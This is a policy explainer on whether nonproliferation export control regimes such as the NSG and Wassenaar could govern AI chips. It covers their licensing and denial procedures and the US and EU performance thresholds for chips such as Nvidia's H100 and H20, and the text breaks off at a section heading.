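# Nonproliferation export control regimes as machinery for controlling AI chips

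## What are the export control regimes, and who belongs to them?

Export control regimes are informal groups of supplier states that agree by consensus on which sensitive goods, software and technology their members should control, and how. The four regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The oldest, the NSG, dates from the mid-1970s, when a handful of governments whose industries sold nuclear equipment wanted to stop customers from using it to build bombs. The later ones deal with chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms. Since October 2022 the United States has used its own export controls to limit China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The regimes are the closest thing governments have to a ready-made system for deciding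 together who gets such chips, but whether they suit that task depends on how they work and who belongs to them.

### Export controls, licences and sanctions

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending a certain kind of item abroad. An exporter applies by stating what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use, and officials approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles licences for most civilian technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The term "export" covers software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, so emailing a blueprint to a foreign customer can need a licence just as shipping the machine would.

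Dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses, are a harder case than weapons. They can be quite ordinary. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the entries member states revised that year included controls on lasers common in car making and shipbuilding. Member states also dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights from the list, having decided that these no longer had any military significance. AI chips are about as dual-use as an item can get, since the same processor can work in a hospital or a weapons laboratory without modification.

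Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguish export controls from sanctions in a 2026 backgrounder. Governments use export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, to stop weapons spreading and to protect international security. They impose sanctions on a particular state or end user to change its behaviour. Bromley and Maletta add that the line has become blurred. The US chip rules, for example, are legally export controls, but they treat some countries much more harshly than others and are aimed mainly at China.

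United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to have adequate export controls on items related to weapons of mass destruction, but each government decides exactly what those controls contain. Working out which valves and alloys to control takes nuclear engineering expertise that a small country may lack, and few countries want to do it from scratch. The regimes do this technical work and publish the results as control lists, which specify the items that need a licence to export.

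### The four regimes

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, the first such test by a country that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. Seven supplier states reacted by forming a "London Club", which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), as Brockmann and Héau recount in *The multilateral export control regimes*. (The NSG's *Participants* page dates its founders' membership to 1974; SIPRI's backgrounder dates the group to 1975.) The club drew up a list of nuclear items whose sale triggers inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, then did very little between 1978 and 1991. In 1992 the members added guidelines for dual-use equipment, material and technology with nuclear applications. The group now has 48 participating governments.

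The Australia Group also began after an embarrassing discovery. In early 1984, a UN investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had obtained precursor chemicals, equipment and materials from several Western states. Australia brought supplier governments together the following year. According to the Australia Group (2025), its fifteen original members concentrated on chemical weapons. The group later extended its coverage to biological weapons and the equipment for producing both, and it now includes 42 countries and the European Union.

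The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict trade in missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 its members extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It focuses mainly on rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and know-how for building them. It has 35 members.

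The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods and technologies. It is the most important regime for AI chips because semiconductors are general-purpose electronics, and the regimes' members have tried to control them through Wassenaar's dual-use list. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes its predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to communist states from 1950 until March 1994. CoCom's 17 members agreed on who their adversary was. Wassenaar's 42 participating states include Russia, and its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology anywhere, without naming an adversary. People who want an alliance to keep AI chips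 from China are asking for something closer to CoCom than to Wassenaar.

### What membership commits a state to

None of the four regimes has its own treaty. Brockmann and Héau describe their guidelines and lists as politically rather than legally binding, and each participating state has to implement them through its own laws and licensing office. If all 42 Wassenaar states agreed to control a new chip, no shipment would stop until governments changed their national rules. The European Union does part of this for its members by basing its common export control law on the regimes' lists.

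No one formally checks on members, either. The MTCR has no compliance or verification provisions, and partners raise doubts about one another's conduct bilaterally. The regimes have few permanent staff. Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna, and the Australia Group has an informal one inside the Australian foreign ministry. The MTCR has no formal secretariat, so France distributes its documents, while Japan is the point of contact for the NSG. The Australia Group (2026) stressed in its latest annual statement that participants keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement and judge proliferation risks for themselves.

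The consensus rule does constrain the regimes. Every participating state has to accept a change before it is adopted, whether it is a new list entry or a new member. India has lobbied for years to join the NSG, with public support from the United States, but is still not a member. In 2022 and 2023, the members of the NSG could not agree even on a public statement about their annual meeting, and neither could those of the MTCR. Russia has used the rule to block new list entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and this obstruction is the main reason governments have looked for ways around the regimes.

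Members have a say over the control lists and attend meetings where officials exchange information on smuggling attempts and refused licences. Membership does not entitle a state to buy other members' technology. MTCR partners have said so explicitly, and the MTCR guidelines apply equally to exports to partners and to anyone else.

### AI chips and the states that matter to them

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for computer graphics. GPUs provide the speed and computing power that AI needs to process vast amounts of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). US firms design most of them, chiefly Nvidia, with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) a distant second. Neither company owns the factories, so both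 send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer of chips. For advanced models, this is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Computing power matters because training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, and answering users afterwards takes more computation. A developer with more chips can train bigger models and run more experiments. Chips are also easier to intercept than data and algorithms because they have to be physically shipped, while data and algorithms can be sent over the internet. However, a customer abroad can still rent remote access to chips.

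TSMC and Nvidia cannot do without suppliers in other countries. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the specialised machinery for chip factories, and South Korean firms make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) matter because chips pass through them or go into data centres there, and some may end up with buyers whom the United States wants to exclude. The table gives each state's position, with the year it joined where the regimes' published records show it.

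| State | Role in the chip trade | NSG | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips | Yes (1974) | Yes | Yes (1987) | Yes |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | Yes (1978) | Yes | Yes (1990) | Yes |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Yes (1974) | Yes | Yes (1987) | Yes |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Yes (1995) | Yes | Yes (2001) | Yes |
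| Taiwan | Makes most AI chips | No | No | No | No |
| China | Main target of US controls | Yes (2004) | No | No | No |
| Russia | Also a target of US controls | Yes (1974) | No | Yes (1995) | Yes |
| India | Growing data-centre market | No | Yes (2018) | Yes (2016) | Yes (2017) |
| Singapore | Transit hub | No | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | Transit hub and data centres | No | No | No | No |
| UAE | Transit hub and data centres | No | No | No | No |

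The table's list of Australia Group members is the one the group published when India joined (Australia Group, 2018), and no country has joined since.

Chip designs, chipmaking machines and memory all come from states that belong to all four regimes. This helps anyone hoping to reuse the system, because those governments already have the laws and licensing officers, and they have known one another for decades. The gap is in the middle of the supply chain, where Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state, and the three transit hubs belong to no regime. China belongs only to the NSG. It applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s, but according to Bromley and Maletta the applications stalled because members still had concerns about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest. Russia has a full vote in the one regime that deals with chips.

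The latest US rule makes the mismatch clearer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in November 2026 BIS imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a legally exported item to a forbidden user, use or country. Of the five countries, only Brazil belongs to any of the regimes, and the two it belongs to, the NSG and the MTCR, have little to do with chips.

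Many non-members, including several in the table, still write the regimes' lists into their own law. A state can also declare itself an adherent, meaning that it follows the lists without joining, but few have done so formally. The Australia Group gained Albania and Montenegro in 2025, its first adherents since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. The MTCR had four at the end of 2023: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Few AI chips are made or traded in any of these countries.

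A chip hub that copies the regimes' lists without being a member can attend the technical briefings they hold for non-members, but it has no vote on what goes on the lists, and its officials are absent when members discuss which buyers they have refused and why. It also copies any gaps in the lists, and US restrictions on advanced semiconductors have often gone beyond what the regimes agreed. Singapore or Malaysia could follow Wassenaar's list exactly and still leave uncontrolled some chips that the US wants to stop.

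### US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The United States wrote its main rules on AI chips outside the regimes and has revised them often. The Congressional Research Service traces the revisions up to September 2025, and Morrison Foerster covers the most recent ones. BIS made the January 2026 change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them.
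- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall below them.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorts countries into three groups.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where before it presumed refusal.
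- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to chips through data centres and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

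## How does a regime turn a shared list into refused exports?

Member governments, rather than the export control regime itself, refuse exports. The regime's technical experts propose an entry for the control list, the members agree to it, and each government copies it into national law. An exporter of the item then has to apply for a licence, and officials in its own country decide whether to trust the buyer. If they refuse, they notify the other members, and any member whose companies receive the same order should consult them before approving it. The NSG and the Australia Group have all of these steps, but Wassenaar, the regime that covers chips, has no duty to consult and only weak versions of several other steps.

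### From proposal to national law

The NSG describes its procedures in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Proposals go through a Consultative Group of officials, which meets between the annual plenaries and can refer technical questions to a Technical Experts Group. The experts advise on whether to add an entry, delete it or change its thresholds, and all 48 member governments have to accept the result. The members set up the experts' group only in 2013, after a three-year review of the lists that produced 54 amendments.

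The NSG keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers items, such as enrichment plants, that are "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing fissile material. Selling these items triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that confirm nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The dual-use list covers industrial goods that could make a major contribution to a bomb programme. Its entries are narrow because members want to catch only items that are both "significant" and "controllable".

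The Australia Group has a shorter route to changing its list. Licensing and policy officials settle most changes in an Implementation Meeting, usually without going back to the plenary (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Between meetings, a proposal can pass if no member objects before a deadline. Brockmann credits the group with the most consistent record of agreeing list changes, and it is also the only regime without Russia. Even there, members hesitate to list emerging technologies, partly because the technical characteristics that might define an entry are still changing and partly for fear of losing business. Many prefer catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items when officials suspect a weapons use.

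Each government then has to change its own law. The UK government (2025) prints a code letter under each entry copied from a regime: N for the NSG's dual-use list, A for the Australia Group, W for Wassenaar. Adoption can be slow. Brockmann and Héau record that Australia Group members agreed in June 2023 to control dipropylamine, a precursor for chemical weapons. The US control took effect on 23 December 2024, according to *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In another case, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a single rule to adopt NSG decisions from 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013, at least eight years after the oldest. Such delays do limited harm when the item is a chemical, because its formula never changes. But chip designers bring out a new generation every year or two, so an entry for AI chips could be out of date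 before most members had adopted it.

### The licensing decision

The NSG's dual-use guidelines, which appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), require two documents before a government approves a sale: the end user's statement of how and where it will use the item, and an assurance that neither the item nor any copy of it will be used in a nuclear explosive or in fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also get a promise that no one will pass the item to a third country without the supplier's consent.

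Licensing officers then weigh the buyer and the country. They check whether the state is party to the NPT and has put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, and whether the buyer has diverted an earlier purchase or taken part in illegal procurement. They also check that the item suits its stated use and that the use makes sense for the buyer. For example, they would question a furniture maker's order for radiation-hardened cameras, which are on the list.

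Trigger List items face a stricter condition. Since 1992, NSG members have agreed to sell them to a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, a policy called full-scope safeguards. Outside inspectors then keep checking after the sale, which is more than any licensing office can do alone. Members can make exceptions if they all agree. In 2008 they agreed to let suppliers sell to India's safeguarded civil facilities, although India kept other facilities outside safeguards. According to the IAEA document, members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The regime is meant to approve most nuclear trade while stopping a small, fairly well-defined part of it.

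The standard for refusal differs in the other regimes. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapons programme, or that the risk of diversion is significant. MTCR members apply a strong presumption of denial to the largest missiles and drones, so they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. In both cases officials can say what they are trying to prevent.

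Wassenaar gives its members much more discretion. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), each state has sole responsibility for its decisions, and the arrangement targets no state or group of states and does not impede genuine civil transactions. Members promise "extreme vigilance" for the most sensitive items, but each applies its own national conditions. Members are also supposed to control everything on the list, but Russia and Ukraine recorded in a footnote that they regard the list as a reference. Two members could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same order without breaking the rules.

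### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

Refusing an export licence achieves little if a foreign competitor then fills the order. The exporter loses the sale, and its government becomes less willing to refuse the next one. The regimes address this through denial notifications, which tell other members about refused licences, and the no-undercut rule, which commits members to consult the government that refused an export before approving it themselves. They can still approve the sale after the consultation.

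NSG members adopted both measures for dual-use items in 1992. The Australia Group rule applies to an "essentially identical" export, which means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. The rule therefore doesn't cover a sale to a buyer's new front company, although an alert officer may still make the connection. It also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, so a government that stops an unlisted item on suspicion cannot be sure that other members will consult it before allowing the sale.

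Wassenaar's procedure is weaker at each point. For most dual-use items, members report refusals only as totals, twice a year. The suggested contents include the destination country, item number, quantity and reason, but not the buyer's name. Members report individual refusals only for items on two shorter lists, Sensitive and Very Sensitive. Those reports name the consignee and end user, and should arrive within 30 days, or 60 at the latest. But a refusal doesn't bind other members. One that approves an essentially identical sale within three years has only to notify the others, and only if the item is on one of the two shorter lists. The notice is due within 30 to 60 days after the licence is approved, by which time the goods may have shipped.

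How well members keep these promises is hard to measure, because the notices are confidential. The best public evidence is *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO. It concluded that members shared licensing information too slowly and incompletely for the regimes to track what countries of concern were trying to buy. GAO also confirmed that the United States itself had not reported 27 refusals of items on the Australia Group's lists. Other members probably left refusals unreported too, since even the country pressing hardest for the system did so, and the regimes have no means of enforcing compliance.

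### How long the nuclear machinery took

The NPT, in force since 1970, forbids its members from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. It does not list the equipment. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), fifteen states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. They agreed on a short list, but it did not apply to suppliers outside the treaty, including France.

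India's 1974 nuclear test prompted a second attempt. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to argue that the group founded afterwards remained incomplete until the 1990s. Its members agreed fairly quickly on a Trigger List and on guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978. They could not agree on full-scope safeguards because France refused and wanted nothing resembling CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee. They also never seriously discussed dual-use goods, which British officials called "grey area" items. The full group did not meet for fourteen years after September 1977.

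Pakistan's purchases show the consequences of this gap. As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which regulate the frequency of an electricity supply. Lifts and many other machines use them, but certain high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. No agreed list covered inverters. Britain imposed its own control in 1978 and then had to approach other governments individually, first five whose companies made inverters and then six whose companies might make them. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. The NSG now includes inverters, which it calls frequency changers, as the first entry in the enrichment chapter of its dual-use list.

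Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods. That is plausible, but his own evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Britain was wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, a member of the group, and France preferred informal approaches.

In the early 1990s governments discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. It had bought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build Trigger List equipment, so governments could no longer defend controlling only finished nuclear equipment. NSG members met in The Hague in March 1991, and a working group then met four times in nine months and reached consensus on a dual-use list by February 1992. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the list at some 65 items. The Warsaw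 plenary that April also adopted full-scope safeguards, which France's decision to join the NPT had made possible.

Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later pointed out that officials had known about the dual-use problem for years before Iraq. The war brought them the support they needed. The technical work took nine months, but governments took eighteen years, and needed a scandal, to reach political agreement. Catch-all controls followed only in 2004, thirty years after India's test. Experts from the chip-making states could probably also draft entries for AI chips within a year. Their governments would still have to agree on whom to refuse, and no discovery comparable to the one in Iraq has pushed them to do so.

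### How the lists reach non-members

A government becomes an official adherent of the NSG by writing to the head of the IAEA to declare that it will follow the guidelines. No one verifies the declaration. Adherence brings no rights and does not automatically lead to membership. Only six states had adhered by 2025. Brockmann suggests that governments see adherence as second-class membership.

Far more states copy the lists, which helps them meet their duty under Resolution 1540, the first international legal requirement to have export controls. The Philippines passed a nuclear safety law in 2025 that defines controlled items by the NSG's documents. The definition, as quoted in Philippine Energy Law Terms, also covers any other items that the NSG or the IAEA may determine, so the NSG can change what Philippine law controls without the Philippines having a vote. *The Strategic Goods Control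 Bill, 2026*, before Kenya's National Assembly, provides for a national control list, licensing and end-use control.

Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, but not conventional arms or computing power as such. A country therefore does not breach the resolution merely by letting AI servers pass through its ports without a licence. Some states will still choose to copy Wassenaar's list, particularly if they adopt the EU's combined list.

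### A rotor machine and an AI server

A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled metal or composite cylinder called a rotor. Manufacturers can make a metal rotor with a flow-forming machine, which uses rollers to squeeze metal along a rotating core. The same process makes car wheels and gas cylinders. The NSG lists such a machine if it has three or more rollers and can be fitted with computer control. It also lists the cores, called mandrels, for forming rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 400 millimetres.

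Suppose a manufacturer in an NSG state receives an order for one of these machines from a country without nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, a US company receives an order for a server containing eight advanced AI chips. The table shows how each order moves through the process.

| Step | Flow-forming machine | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed entry | 48 governments share one definition | **Partial:** Wassenaar lists electronics, but US chip rules go further |
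| National law | Every NSG member undertakes to apply it | **Partial:** the United States and any states that choose to match it |
| Buyer's assurance | No use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work | **Partial:** a buyer can sign a promise, but no regime has defined the forbidden uses |
| Check on the country | NPT membership and IAEA safeguards | **No equivalent:** no treaty puts data centres under international inspection |
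| Report of a refusal | Notice to the other NSG members | **No equivalent** for chips that only national rules cover |
| Competing supplier | Must consult before approving | **No equivalent:** Wassenaar requires notice only after approval, and only for its most sensitive items |

The check on the country is the hardest to replace. An officer looking at the flow-forming machine can establish whether the state has full-scope safeguards, and a factory that makes wheels has visible customers and a plausible need for the machine. Safeguards do not cover the machine, since it is a dual-use item, but inspectors are in the country looking for the nuclear material that an enrichment plant would need. A server can process medical scans one day and run weapons simulations the next, for a tenant in another country who is not named in the licence, and leave no comparable trace.

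Wassenaar's lack of a no-undercut rule may matter less for AI chips, at least the most advanced ones. The rule exists elsewhere because several countries make flow-forming machines, and one can make a sale that another has refused. US firms design most AI chips, so a US refusal leaves the buyer with few equal alternatives. The most likely substitutes are a reseller abroad that already holds legally exported servers, or a Chinese chipmaker. Even a strict no-undercut rule would not oblige the reseller's government or China's to consult Washington, because the reseller may need no new licence from a regime member and China does not belong to Wassenaar.

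## Can a control list define an AI chip?

Except under catch-all controls, officials can require a licence only for items they can describe, and AI chips are hard to describe because their materials and shape don't distinguish them from the graphics processor in a gaming computer. US officials therefore define them by how fast they do arithmetic, in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards containing such chips, so an exporter cannot avoid the licence by shipping the chips inside a server. The definition is precise enough to enforce, but keeping it useful for more than a year or two has been much harder.

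### How 3A090 measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each computation as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. AI chips can run faster at lower precision, but a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for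 both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. Many data sheets also list a higher speed for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip zeros, but exporters have to leave that figure out.

Nvidia rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 gives a TPP of 4,992. The H100, from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. By this measure, one H100 equals almost seven H20s.

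The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. Only processing dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. The H100 has three times the performance in roughly the same area, and its density is 19.4. The H20 uses the H100's die with much of its computing capacity switched off, and its density is 2.9.

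These are the thresholds in the February 2025 text:

| Paragraph | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; **or** TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; **or** TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

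The density test stops designers from escaping the TPP threshold by splitting a big chip into smaller ones. If an A100 were split into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover them because their density would remain about 6.0. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) also made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, a separate controlled item.

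The entry's only exemption based on purpose is for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres and that have a TPP below 4,800. Exporters of such chips with a higher TPP may be able to use a licence exception, which lets them ship without an individual licence if they meet certain conditions. Gaming cards have already reached this level. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, higher than the A100's.

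A foundry has more trouble applying the definition, because it usually depends on its customer to tell it how fast a chip will run. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a. Certification of the chip's performance by an approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption, as can evidence that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a crude proxy for AI performance, but a foundry can estimate it themselves from the die's area and the manufacturing process.

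### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing score, on essentially the same measure as today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 only just met both. Link speed mattered because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

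But the second condition also made the rule easy for Nvidia to avoid. The company produced the H800, which kept the full processing performance of the H100, the best chip on the market, but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The slower links made training less efficient. Chinese companies were legally buying the H800 by the spring of 2023.

BIS responded a year after the original rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old parameters with simpler paragraphs based on TPP and density. Link speed no longer mattered, and the H800's score was more than three times the threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a new requirement for exporters to notify the government before shipping some chips just below the threshold.

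Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold in one half of 3A090.b, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold in the other. The H20 has less than half the H100's processing performance but faster memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. To answer a user, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. The H20 was therefore poor for training but competitive with the H100 at running finished models. The later memory control did not cover it either, because 3A090.c excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by letter in April 2025, about eighteen months after the rule it was designed to fit.

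The January 2026 rule kept the thresholds in 3A090 and added new ones for exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). Officials may consider an export there case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit a product already on sale.

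The same rule requires an independent US laboratory to test samples before shipment. Before the rule, chips were classified by the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. A company selling chips rarely understates their speed, but one aiming just below a threshold has a reason to.

### Earlier attempts to measure computers

Governments had faced the same problem with ordinary computers. In its last years CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, rated them by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Wassenaar inherited the measure, and the thresholds had to rise as the computers on the market got faster. In 1996 the United States required licences to export computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. By 2002 it had raised that threshold 27-fold, to 190,000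 MTOPS, in response to faster ordinary computers rather than greater trust in the buyers.

James Lewis, a critic of US chip controls, recalls in *H200* that Apple ran a commercial in 1999 showing tanks surrounding a supposedly dangerous Mac. He complains that under the MTOPS system, officials had to keep updating the thresholds as chips improved and foreign suppliers caught up, and that buyers could get around the thresholds by combining several weaker chips. Both problems apply to AI chips. The second is arguably worse now, since AI developers routinely combine thousands of chips and a density test doesn't stop a customer from ordering more H20s. Lewis concludes that chip controls will mainly strengthen China's own industry, but the metric's failings alone don't establish that.

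In December 2005 Wassenaar's members replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. The United States adopted the formula in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the formula in 32 pages. The threshold rose from an initial 0.75 weighted teraflops to 70 by December 2022.

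### What Wassenaar's list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) shows why that threshold misses most AI chips. APP counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a processor that cannot do them scores zero, however fast it is at lower precision. This made sense when the worry was scientific simulations, including those of nuclear weapons, which need high precision, but neural networks work well with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

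The H100 can do up to 67 teraflops of 64-bit arithmetic. The formula multiplies this by 0.9 for a vector processor, which is built to work on long rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other processor. The results, about 60 and 20, are both below the threshold of 70. Eight H100s in one server could exceed it if officials treated them as sharing memory. Nvidia's later B300 is much faster for AI but reaches only slightly more than one teraflop at 64 bits, so an eight-chip B300 server scores below 10, making it less sensitive on Wassenaar's measure than a single H100.

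Another entry covers "neural computers", which it defines as devices whose hardware can alter the weights and number of connections between components in response to earlier data. A graphics processor doesn't meet this definition, because it stores a neural network's weights in memory as ordinary numbers, and software changes them. The electronics category also lists "neural network integrated circuits", without a definition or performance threshold. A licensing office could perhaps stretch that term to cover an H100, but another office could just as reasonably decline to.

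More recent changes have not filled the gap. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) compares the EU's previous list with a new one based on Wassenaar's list of December 2024 and records no change to the 70-teraflop threshold. None of the revisions the Wassenaar Arrangement highlighted after its December 2025 plenary concerned AI chips.

### What the EU added in 2025

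The EU now has an entry for AI chips. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the 2025 update included, for the first time, items that the regimes had not agreed on, and numbered them in a "500" series. The note describes one group as advanced computing integrated circuits and electronic assemblies. Its example is field programmable logic devices, which are chips that a customer can rewire electronically after buying them. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) uses the same example. A reader of either summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that the EU does not control AI processors.

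The legal text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which was adopted on 8 September 2025 and took effect on 15 November. Its entry for programmable devices, 3A502.i, covers circuit boards and equipment with more than a certain number of programmable inputs. AI chips come under 3A501.a.16, which covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers and assemblies containing those circuits, much as 4A090 does in the United States.

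The EU took its TPP formula from 3A090 almost word for word, but one of its worked examples contains an error. In the American text, a chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The European version raises the 8-bit figure to 750 trillion, which correctly gives the EU threshold of 6,000, but leaves the 16-bit figure at 300 trillion, which still gives 4,800. An exporter should presumably follow the threshold rather than the example.

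The two entries also differ in substance. The European one has a higher threshold, no density test and no lower band. If a designer cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958 and a density of 19.4. The US entry would cover the pieces, but the European one would not. The table applies the successive definitions to Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Density | US entry, 2022 | US entry since 2023 | EU entry, 2025 |
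|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered | **Not covered** |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | **Not covered** | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | **Not covered** | **Not covered** | **Not covered** |

### Could a regime keep the threshold up to date?

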